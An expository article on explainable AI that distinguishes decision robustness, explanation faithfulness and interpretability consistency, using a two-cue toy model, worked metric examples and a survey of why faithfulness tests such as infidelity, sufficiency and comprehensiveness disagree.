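# Decision robustness, explanation faithfulness and interpretability consistency as separate properties of a model

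## What are the three properties?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that studies why a model produced a particular output. Its methods attach an explanation to a decision, such as a heatmap over an X-ray or a ranked list of the factors behind a refused loan. People who build, regulate or use these systems often use a single word, "robust" or "reliable", for at least three different properties: decision robustness (whether the decision holds when circumstances change), explanation faithfulness (whether the explanation describes what the model did), and interpretability consistency (whether explanations stay similar when circumstances change).

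A classifier can give the same correct answer for two mammograms of the same breast while its heatmap changes. For example, it might report a lesion both in an image taken at the usual radiation dose and in a grainier one taken at a lower dose. The heatmap's brightest patch could be on the lesion in the first image but near the edge of the breast in the second. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US Food and Drug Administration, measured heatmap shifts of this sort on synthetic mammograms while the model's accuracy stayed steady.

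The diagnosis stayed the same when the dose changed, but the two heatmaps differ. These results don't show whether either heatmap marks the part of the image that drove the diagnosis. The second heatmap may be an artefact of the method that drew it. Or the classifier may have used different tissue in the grainier image, in which case both heatmaps are accurate. Both heatmaps could also be wrong.

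### Models, explainers and explanations

A model can be treated as a function f that takes an input x and returns a decision f(x), which may be a class, an answer or an action. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a system's output equally broadly, to include a loan approval, a list of recommended films and a car's navigation. The mechanism is the computation inside the model that produces the decision. In a large neural network, it consists of millions or billions of arithmetic operations, which nobody can read as a reason. An explainer is a method that produces a readable explanation. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a Harvard synthesis of the formulas researchers use to grade explanations, denotes this explanation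 by E(f, x) because it depends on both the model and the input.

The most common kind of explanation is the attribution, which gives each input feature an importance score. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loan model that depends mostly on credit score and hardly on employment history. An attribution for this model should assign a larger number to credit score than to employment history. A heatmap is an attribution over the pixels of an image. Two widely used attribution methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of f close to x, and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors.

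A rationale is a subset of the input given as the reason for the decision, without scores. If a model labelled a product review negative, the rationale might be the words "stopped working". Rationales often come from attributions. The usual rule is to keep the few highest-scoring features and drop the scores (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

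A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces the whole network's behaviour on a task, such as the few components that are enough for a language model to repeat a name from earlier in a sentence. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before or with its answer, such as "17 times 4 is 68, plus 5 is 73" before the answer 73. The same model writes both the answer and the explanation.

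### What can change between two runs

A condition is anything that differs between two runs. The input may be noisier, as with the lower radiation dose, or a question may be worded differently. The data may change over time, as when this year's loan applicants differ from last year's. Engineers may have retrained the model, or the explainer may have started from a different random seed or with different settings. Subhash and colleagues also count deliberate attacks on the input and changes to a single attribute such as gender. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) considers redundant features, where two columns of data contain the same information.

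Whether a change in the explanation is a fault depends on the condition. A new random seed for the explainer changes neither the model nor the input, so any change in the explanation comes from the explainer alone. But if someone replaces all of a trained model's weights with random numbers, the explanation should change a great deal, and Subhash and colleagues list this as a case where high sensitivity is desirable. Input noise and retraining are harder to judge because the mechanism may also have changed.

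### The definitions

Decision robustness is how far the decision stays the same across conditions. The simplest measure is decision agreement. Write f and x for the model and input in the first run, and f′ and x′ for those in the second (often only one of the two has changed). Then:

decision agreement = number of pairs with f(x) = f′(x′) ÷ number of pairs

If 97 of 100 patients get the same diagnosis at both doses, agreement is 0.97. Some studies instead measure whether decisions stay correct, which can give a different result. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is right about 90 of 100 patients at each dose, but its ten errors fall on ten different people the second time. Accuracy is 0.90 both times, but twenty patients got a different answer, so agreement is only 0.80. The steady accuracy in the mammography study therefore doesn't show how many individual decisions changed. Agreement can also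 miss large changes in the model's output, since a drop in the probability of a lesion from 0.95 to 0.55 usually doesn't change the decision.

Interpretability consistency, or consistency for short, is how alike the explanations are across conditions:

consistency = 1 − mean distance between E(f, x) and E(f′, x′)

The distance runs from 0 for identical explanations to 1 for completely different ones. For example, the first heatmap might give 0.6 of its weight to the lesion, 0.3 to the tissue beside it and 0.1 to the edge of the breast, while the second gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 0.4, so consistency is 0.6. Comparing only the top region would give the same two heatmaps a consistency of 0. Subhash and colleagues list several other ways to compare explanations, including rank correlations and a measure of structural similarity between images. They also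 give formulas that use the largest distance instead of the mean, which can hide a rare large change, though the largest distance may reflect a single unusual case. Consistency scores from different studies are therefore rarely comparable.

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) applies the one-minus-distance formula to models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. The researchers added small random noise ten times to each of 30 test cases and compared the importance scores before and after. For a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, SHAP scored 0.902 and LIME 0.700. Both were explaining the same classifier, so the gap comes from the explainers. The highest score in the study, 0.978, went to SHAP on another tree-based model. That score is somewhat suspect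 because SHAP gave every feature zero importance for some inputs on which the model was nearly certain, and two all-zero explanations count as perfectly consistent. The researchers had to add a tiny constant to these explanations before they could compute a distance.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did on a given input. Shanklin and colleagues treat it as a relation between one explanation, e, and the model on one input, which gives a formula of the form:

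faithfulness = Faith(e; x, f)

The formula involves only one run and one explanation. To apply it, a tester usually measures a number such as the probability of the predicted class and checks whether it responds to changes in the input as the explanation implies. For the low-dose heatmap, the tester could blank out the bright patch near the edge of the breast and see whether the probability of a lesion falls. Researchers have proposed many such checks, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

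Decision robustness compares a model's decisions with each other, and interpretability consistency compares its explanations with each other. Only explanation faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. An auditor could therefore measure consistency from stored heatmaps without running the model, but could not tell from the heatmaps alone whether they were faithful.

The NIST report draws part of this distinction in its four principles. An explainable system should supply an explanation; the intended audience should understand it; it should correctly reflect how the system reached its output; and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when sufficiently confident. The third principle, explanation accuracy, is the same as faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues call it "a distinct concept from decision accuracy", which is whether the system's judgement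 was correct. Either the explanation or the decision can be correct without the other being correct. None of the four principles requires consistency, and the report allows for different explanations of the same thing. For example, a neuroscience professor might describe a finding in full technical detail to a colleague and more simply to an undergraduate, and the simpler version need not be false.

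### Plausibility

A radiologist would probably prefer the first heatmap because it marks the lesion. That preference is based on plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Lago and colleagues describe a flawed classifier that separates sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the image background. A heatmap that highlighted this information would look absurd to a doctor, but it would correctly show what the classifier did.

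The opposite combination, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, is more dangerous. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Such an explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing about it would prompt the judge to doubt it. They also argue that human raters cannot grade faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation.

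Even when an explanation helps users, that is little evidence that it is faithful. In another invented case, an explainer highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer. NIST's second principle, that explanations be "meaningful", is a different requirement, because a reader can understand an explanation without being convinced by it.

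### Rival names

The literature has no standard names for these properties. Nofshin and colleagues report over 100 formulas for properties of explanations in the Harvard synthesis, more than 23 of them for robustness. The table lists the most common alternative names. Several are from a review by Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, which divides explanation quality into twelve properties.

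| Property | Other names |
|---|---|
| Decision robustness | robustness, generalizability, (low) model sensitivity |
| Interpretability consistency | stability, continuity, explanation robustness, (low) explanation sensitivity |
| Faithfulness | fidelity, correctness, explanation accuracy, truthfulness |
| Plausibility | coherence, persuasiveness |

"Robustness" is the most confusing term because sources apply it to different properties. NIST's AI risk management framework uses it for a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under varied circumstances, which concerns decisions. Ralinirina and colleagues use it for the consistency of explanations. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) applies it to the explainer, which is robust if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*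 (2025), Schuster and Boge reserve "explanatory robustness" for agreement between different explainers, such as SHAP and LIME, on the same decision. They call the steadiness of a single explainer "explanation method robustness", which also requires that clearly different cases get different explanations. An explainer that produced the same heatmap for every patient would be perfectly consistent but would fail this requirement.

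Other terms also vary in meaning between papers. Nauta and colleagues use "consistency" only to mean that identical inputs get identical explanations, and use "continuity" to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, includes similar explanations for similar cases in its definition of "interpretable", so under that definition an inconsistent explanation is not interpretable.

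"Fidelity" usually means faithfulness, but when an explanation is itself a small model, it can mean, more narrowly, the share of the original model's decisions that the small model reproduces. A decision tree that matches a neural network on 95 percent of cases has a fidelity of 0.95 in this sense, even if it reaches those decisions in a very different way.

The hardest mix-up to spot is in the tests for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many of these tests rest on the unstated assumption that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Anyone who accepts this can treat an explanation that changes while the decision stays the same as proof that the explainer is unfaithful. For the mammogram at two doses, the assumption rules out in advance the possibility that the classifier used different tissue each time.

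## Can each property hold while the others fail?

Any one or two of the three properties can hold while the others fail. A model with two inputs is enough to show almost all of these cases, and readers can work out every number by hand.

### A model with two cues

Suppose a model takes two cues, a and b, each between 0 and 1, such as the strengths of two signs of disease in a scan. Its score is the larger of the two, max(a, b), and it decides "yes" if the score is above 0.5.

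At the input (1, 0.2) the first cue sets the score. Removing it (setting it to zero) lowers the score from 1 to 0.2 and changes the decision to "no", while removing the second cue changes nothing. At (0.2, 1) the roles swap. The decision is "yes" for both inputs, but the faithful rationale is "the first cue" for one and "the second cue" for the other. The two rationales have nothing in common, so consistency is 0. Shapley attributions, measured against an input of all zeros, overlap slightly. They are 0.9 and 0.1 at the first input and 0.1 and 0.9 at the second, which gives a consistency of 0.2.

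An explainer that returns "the first cue" for every input has a perfect consistency of 1. But at (0.2, 1), removing the first cue leaves the score at exactly 1, so the explanation there is wrong. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) notes that the explanation least sensitive to its input is always a constant one, which it calls "vacuous".

The two-cue model also contradicts the assumption from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that similar decisions on similar inputs mean similar reasoning. Although (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) are not similar inputs, even a small change to an input can switch a model to quite different evidence. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, give the example of a decision tree and two inputs that differ only in the feature tested at the root. The inputs go down different branches, so their explanations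 should differ, however close the inputs are.

Text models can behave the same way. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a sentiment classifier that could see only the words an earlier stage had selected. For 31.8 percent of sentences, they could replace about a tenth of the words with synonyms and get the same decision, even though the new selection shared no words with the original one. Because they searched for such rewordings, the figure doesn't measure how often this happens by chance. They also point out that an unchanged decision is weak evidence about a model's reasoning, since a two-class model that reasoned at random would still repeat its decision half the time.

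### Two correct explanations of one decision

At (1, 1), removing either cue alone leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. An explainer could return "the first cue" on one run and "the second cue" on the next, even though the model, input and computation were the same. Both explanations would be correct in the sense that the cue each one names is enough to produce a "yes".

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, make this sense precise. They define a sufficient reason as a minimal set of the input's characteristics that guarantees the decision whatever the other characteristics are. Their example is a college admissions classifier that admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and also have applied before, have high grades, or have work experience. It admits Greg, who passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but does not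 have high grades. He has two sufficient reasons, the exam with the earlier application and the exam with the work experience, so his case is like (1, 1). The classifier also admits Susan, a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has high grades but no work experience. Her only sufficient reason is the exam with the high grades, which doesn't apply to Greg.

Darwiche and Hirth recover a single explanation by joining all the sufficient reasons with "or". They call the result the complete reason. Greg got in because he passed the exam and had either applied before or worked. At (1, 1), the complete reason is "the first cue or the second". For larger models, the complete reason may be too long to be useful. According to *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021), even a small tree can have exponentially many sufficient reasons for one input, some of them very different from each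 other.

Researchers who study causation have long argued over the same case. In *Causes and Explanations*, two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match would have burned it down. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) has a version with one arsonist and a bolt of lightning, where the formula for the fire is the maximum of the two, as in the two-cue model. Earlier forms of the Halpern-Pearl definition count the match and the lightning each as a cause of the fire, while the modified definition counts each only as part of a cause.

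Explainers differ in a similar way. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) shows that Shapley methods and methods that look for a smallest sufficient subset have different correct answers, even on trivial models. At (1, 1), Shapley values give each cue 0.5, while a sufficient-subset method returns one cue, chosen arbitrarily. A method that removed one cue at a time would give both cues zero.

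### All eight combinations

The table has an example for every combination of the three properties. "Faithful" here means both explanations are faithful, and "consistent" means they are identical. In the two-cue rows, the explanation is the cue that supposedly set the score.

| Same decision? | Faithful? | Consistent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Two-cue model at (1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.2). The explainer returns the larger cue: first, first. |
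| Yes | Yes | No | Two-cue model at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). The explainer returns the larger cue: first, second. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Two-cue model at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). The explainer always returns the first cue. |
| Yes | No | No | Two-cue model at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). The explainer returns the smaller cue: second, first. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Linear scorer 0.6a + 0.4b at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.4). The explainer returns the weights: 0.6 and 0.4 both times. |
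| No | Yes | No | Two-cue model at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). The explainer returns the larger cue: first, second. |
| No | No | Yes | Two-cue model at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). The explainer always returns the first cue. |
| No | No | No | Two-cue model at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). The explainer returns the smaller cue: second, first. |

All eight rows are possible, so measuring two of the properties never tells you the third. The properties can also diverge in trained models. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested several ways of using explanations to guide a model's training. One method could make the model's decisions more robust when a misleading shortcut in the data shifted, while making its explanations less faithful.

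The linear scorer's row is the most open to dispute. The score falls from 0.52 to 0.46, which crosses the threshold of 0.5 and flips the decision. The reported weights are the same and exactly right both times, because the score always rises by 0.6 for each unit of a and by 0.4 for each unit of b. But a reader can't work out from the weights alone which decision the model made.

This row is impossible for some kinds of explanation. Darwiche and Hirth prove that two inputs sharing a sufficient reason must get the same decision. SHAP's scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so they can't all stay the same when the output changes. With an input of zeros as the baseline, the linear scorer's SHAP scores would change from 0.36 and 0.16 to 0.30 and 0.16.

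*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) requires that inputs with the same explanation get the same decision, so the unchanged weights would count as unfaithful. The paper calls this requirement "consistency", but it is quite different from keeping explanations alike across conditions. SHAP meets the paper's requirement perfectly, but LIME and a gradient reported without the model's offset do not. The weights are enough to explain how the score responds to each feature, but they only partly explain why the decision was a no.

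Their requirement doesn't always separate good explainers from bad ones, though. Suppose the inputs to the two-cue model are spread evenly over all possible values, so that three quarters of them get a "yes". The explainer that always returns the first cue and the one that correctly returns the larger cue then both score 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 on Dasgupta and colleagues' measure, because the name of a cue doesn't indicate whether its value is above 0.5.

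*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* excludes constant explanations another way, by requiring that, close to a given input, the explanation change at least in proportion to the model's output. Where the output jumps, the explanation must jump too, so no explainer can meet the condition there and also be stable under small perturbations. The condition excludes an explainer that always returns the first cue, but it also excludes the linear scorer's weights, which are exactly right, because they stay fixed while the score changes.

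### The link between faithfulness and consistency

None of the properties implies another, but if explanations are accurate enough, the distance between them does carry information about the model. Assume that each run has one exactly faithful explanation, M for the first run and M′ for the second. The explainer reports E and E′, and each is within some error e of the true one. Going from M to M′ by way of the two reported explanations can't be shorter than going directly, so:

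d(M, M′) ≤ d(M, E) + d(E, E′) + d(E′, M′) ≤ d(E, E′) + 2e

The same argument with the true and reported explanations swapped gives d(E, E′) ≤ d(M, M′) + 2e. Together:

the reported distance and the true distance differ by at most 2e

If the explainer's error e is 0.05 and the reported explanations are 0.6 apart, the true explanations are between 0.5 and 0.7 apart, so this error can't account for most of the change. If e is 0.3, the true distance could be anything from 0 to the maximum of 1, and we could infer nothing about the model from the same reported change. A shift is evidence of a change in the model only if it is larger than 2e.

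A tester can also use the bound to prove unfaithfulness from inconsistency. If the tester changes only the explainer's random seed, the true distance is 0. If the two explanations are 0.6 apart, at least one of them must then be off by 0.3 or more. This works only because the tester knows that the model and the input stayed the same.

Yeh and colleagues prove a related result that doesn't need M. They define infidelity as the average squared difference between the output change an attribution predicts for an input perturbation and the actual change. If the attribution's predictions vary much more than the model's outputs in the neighbourhood of an input, infidelity must be large somewhere in that neighbourhood.

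One weak point of the distance bound is that it requires a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. Half the sum of absolute differences satisfies this, but one minus a rank correlation doesn't.

The more serious weakness is that the bound assumes a single true explanation. At (1, 1), "the first cue" and "the second cue" are both correct as sufficient reasons, so e is 0 for each, but they are as far apart as two explanations can be. The bound would imply that the true explanation had changed completely, even though nothing in the model had changed. Taking the complete reason as M avoids the contradiction, but then each one-cue answer is incomplete, so its error is no longer 0. The size of e therefore depends on what someone decides a faithful explanation should contain. Shanklin and colleagues argue that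 the concept of faithfulness leaves such choices open. *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) similarly suggests that there may be no most faithful explanation until someone fixes a definition.

### Three causes of a shifting explanation

A reported explanation can change between two runs because the mechanism changed, the explainer erred, or several explanations fit equally well.

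The mechanism changed between (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) because a different cue set the score. A change in mechanism may show up in one type of explanation and not in another. For example, an engineer could replace max(a, b) with (a + b + |a − b|) ÷ 2, which uses different arithmetic but gives the same score for every input. A circuit should change because the steps inside the model are different, while an attribution based on removing cues should stay the same.

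An explainer's error can look just like a change in the model's mechanism. Yeh and colleagues construct a function of two inputs whose value barely moves, from 16 to 16.1, between the points (20, 11.9) and (20, 12.1). Its gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1), as if the function had switched from one input to the other. Yeh and colleagues judge the gradient unfaithful because at the first point it gives the second input no weight, yet raising that input from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the value from 16 to 18. Liu and colleagues discuss a similar function and think it "too rash" to blame the gradient, because the instability may come from the function itself. The gradient is exactly right about tiny changes but misleading about larger ones, so whether it counts as an error depends on how large a change the explanation is supposed to cover.

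Several explanations fit equally well when the cues tie at (1, 1), and almost equally well when the cues are nearly tied. The first cue is larger at (1, 0.98) and the second is larger at (0.98, 1), so an explainer that returns only the larger cue gives completely different answers for these two inputs. Yet removing the returned cue lowers the score by only 0.02 in each case.

The explanations alone don't show which cause is responsible. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) criticizes stability measures for not distinguishing a fragile explainer from normal variation in the classifier's decision boundary. In the two-cue model, the causes can be told apart by testing each explanation at both inputs, keeping only the cue it identifies and setting the other to zero. If the mechanism changed, each explanation's cue preserves the score at its own input but not at the other.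 For example, the first cue alone gives a score of 1 at (1, 0.2) but only 0.2 at (0.2, 1). If the explainer was wrong, at least one explanation's cue fails to preserve the score at its own input. If both explanations fit equally well, as at (1, 1), either cue alone keeps the score at 1. Real models are harder to diagnose, partly because the causes can combine. A heatmap might shift partly because the classifier used different tissue and partly because of noise in the explainer.

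## How is faithfulness tested, and why do the tests disagree?

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. For example, a tester might blank the part of an image where a heatmap is brightest and see whether the predicted probability of a lesion falls. The tester has to decide what to blank, what to put in its place and what counts as a response, and tests based on different decisions often disagree.

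### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues' infidelity tests whether an attribution predicts how the output changes. In full, the formula is:

infidelity = E_I [ ( I·Φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here x is the input and f(x) is the model's output, a number such as the probability of a lesion. Φ is the attribution, with one score per feature. I is a change subtracted from the input, drawn from a distribution the tester chooses. I·Φ is the predicted drop in output, calculated by multiplying each feature's change by its score and adding the results. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I). E_I is the average over all the changes. A result of 0 is perfect, and there is no upper limit.

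The infidelity score depends heavily on the choice of I. For example, an OR model outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are two attributions for its output at (1, 1). If the tester sets one input at a time to 0, the output stays at 1, so (0, 0) has a perfect infidelity of 0 and (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.25. If the tester sets both inputs to 0 together, the output falls by 1 and the ranking reverses, with (0, 0) scoring 1 and (0.5, 0.5) scoring 0.

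Yeh and colleagues prove that several explainers are each optimal for a different choice of the perturbation I. Gradients are optimal for tiny changes to single features, leave-one-out scores for removing single features, and Shapley values for removing groups of features with a particular weighting. Researchers therefore can't use infidelity to choose the best of these explainers until they decide which changes matter.

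Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text classifiers. Gradient methods did best when the test slightly shifted the numbers that represent each word. Methods that estimate the effect of erasing a word did best when the test erased words, and attention weights did best when the test blocked attention.

Some explainers pass a faithfulness test automatically. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a test that checks whether the attribution scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. SHAP's scores always do. But in the two-cue model at (1, 0.2), an attribution that credited the second cue with the whole output of 1 would also pass, even though the first cue determined that output.

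### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For rationales, the most common tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers:

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

Here j is the class the model predicts for the full input x, and m(·)ⱼ is the probability it assigns to that class. The rationale is r, and x∖r is the input without it. Sufficiency is the drop in probability when the input is reduced to the rationale alone, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed, so higher is better.

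The OR model and an AND model, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, show how much the two scores can differ. For each model, both inputs are 1, removing an input sets it to 0, and the explainer selects the first input as the rationale.

| Model | Full output | Output with only the first input | Output without the first input | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (best) | 0 (worst) |
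| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (worst) | 1 (best) |

In the OR model, the first input is enough for the decision but not necessary, while in the AND model it is necessary but not enough. Both test results are correct. The explanation "the first input" leaves open whether that input is enough or necessary, and each test checks a different one of these properties.

DeYoung and colleagues test an attribution this way by turning it into a rationale made up of the highest-scoring words. They keep either as many words as human annotators typically marked or a series of shares from the top 1 percent to the top 50 percent. They also report results for random scores. On film reviews, the words LIME ranked highest had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random words, and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.330. On reports of medical trials, a model's attention weights were plausible explanations,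 matching the passages that annotators had marked far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014). But they were no more faithful than random scores on this test, with a comprehensiveness of −0.002 against −0.001.

The same name can also refer to different tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines both measures by whether the predicted class changes. If removing a rationale lowers the predicted probability of a lesion from 0.95 to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.40 under the *ERASER* formula but 0 under the class-change definition.

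Scores from different models are not comparable either, as *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows with two linear models. Each has four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and in both cases the weights are a perfect attribution. Removing the inputs one after another, from most to least important, and averaging the drops from the original output gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second model scores higher only because it relies on fewer inputs.

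### What a test has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a test of faithfulness involves three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, how to score the model's response to each, and how to combine the scores. They call these choices a faithfulness specification. Infidelity compares the original input with randomly changed versions, scores each by squared error and takes the mean. Comprehensiveness compares the original with a single version that has the rationale removed, and scores it by the drop in probability. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form.

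They also prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their example, the model's score is 20 when all four features are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The score is 1 with only features 1 and 2 present, 7 with only features 2 and 3, 6 with only features 3 and 4, and 5 with only features 1 and 4. Each attribution's top two features form its rationale.

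| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Attribution A assigns each feature the exact effect of removing it, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, which makes A the worst of the three on sufficiency. A is also the worst on comprehensiveness, because features 3 and 4 still produce a score of 6 without them. B does better than C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Dividing every number by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking, so the reversals don't depend on an unusual scale.

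Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, judge current measures "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues instead think the problem is that faithfulness is incompletely specified. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are different quantities, so they would disagree about the OR model even if testers measured both without error. People agree that an explanation should be accurate about the model, but a rationale or a list of scores leaves unclear exactly what should be true of the model.

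This argument is convincing for conflicts like the one between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. It is less convincing as an account of faithfulness in general, because Shanklin and colleagues' framework admits only tests that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It leaves out the view that a faithful explanation must match the steps inside the model, which is a different concept of faithfulness. Some conflicts may also be ordinary measurement problems, and they acknowledge that the choice of what replaces a removed feature could be either a measurement problem or the kind of conflict their argument describes.

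### Credit-denial notices

If the specification is incomplete, the purpose of an explanation may help complete it. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must send a notice giving the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rule requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so they must be faithful. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination, because a lender that has to give reasons can less easily act on a forbidden one, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct errors.

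Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose which reasons to list in the notice when a machine-learning model denies an application. The method groups related data into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, then lists those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a particular faithfulness test. The test replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and measures how closely the fall in predicted risk tracks the number of listed reasons in each group.

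Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting largely determines which reference to use. A notice explains why the lender denied the applicant instead of approving them, and it should show where the application fell short, so the reference should be someone who only just qualifies. The bank's procedure allows this, but its worked example uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of every variable. They also point to an example in the official interpretation that compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. This support is weaker because another example in the interpretation uses the average of all applicants.

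The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments independently add 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the short history and the high credit use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than fixing either listed reason. If the high credit use were a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

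Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone would solve this case, which works like the AND model, but would fail in a case like the OR model. When two factors are both bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so neither would appear as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases, and they leave how to score and combine the comparisons to later work.

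### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing features can also produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. A classifier that has never seen a mammogram with a black square in it may respond to the square itself, so the drop in probability can reflect both the importance of the hidden tissue and the unfamiliarity of the image. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, add that results can depend on the replacement values, the shape of the removed regions and the order of removal.

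An experiment by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggests the effect can be large. They trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses, and took each tree's explanation from the path it followed to its decision. They used 52,000 images with black backgrounds and another 52,000 with a photographed texture as the background. Blacked-out pixels looked natural only in the first set. They applied four measures of faithfulness to 2,000 images from each set. One measure, the correlation between the importance of the removed pixels and the change in output, fell from an average of 0.79 on black backgrounds to 0.30 on textured ones. Another fell from 0.78 to 0.49, while a third barely changed, from 0.22 to 0.23.

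Miró-Nicolau and colleagues go too far in treating any score short of perfect as a failure of the measure on the grounds that the explanations came directly from the trees. The path is exact, but the importance scores came from a training statistic, not from each feature's effect on the image being explained. A perfect score may also be unattainable, as with the two linear models. And each background had its own tree, so part of the fall from 0.79 to 0.30 may come from the trees. Still, a tester who saw only that fall would probably blame the explanations, even though the same reliable procedure produced them both times.

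The ROAR test deletes the supposedly important features from the data and trains a new model on what remains, so that the model being tested is familiar with the gaps. But this new model isn't the one that made the decision. If two features carry the same information and the original model used only one, the new model can use the other when the first is deleted and lose no accuracy. The deleted feature would then appear unimportant, even though the original model relied on it.

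Another reply is to replace the removed features with something more natural, such as random noise like that in the data, or to remove them less abruptly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, by Huang and Chan (2026), examines "soft" versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. These tests keep each word with a probability equal to its importance score, so they keep more of the text when an explainer gives high scores to everything. On film reviews, random scores led to 80 words being kept on average and a soft sufficiency of 0.132 (higher is better), while integrated gradients, an established explainer, led to 18 words being kept and a soft sufficiency of only 0.089.

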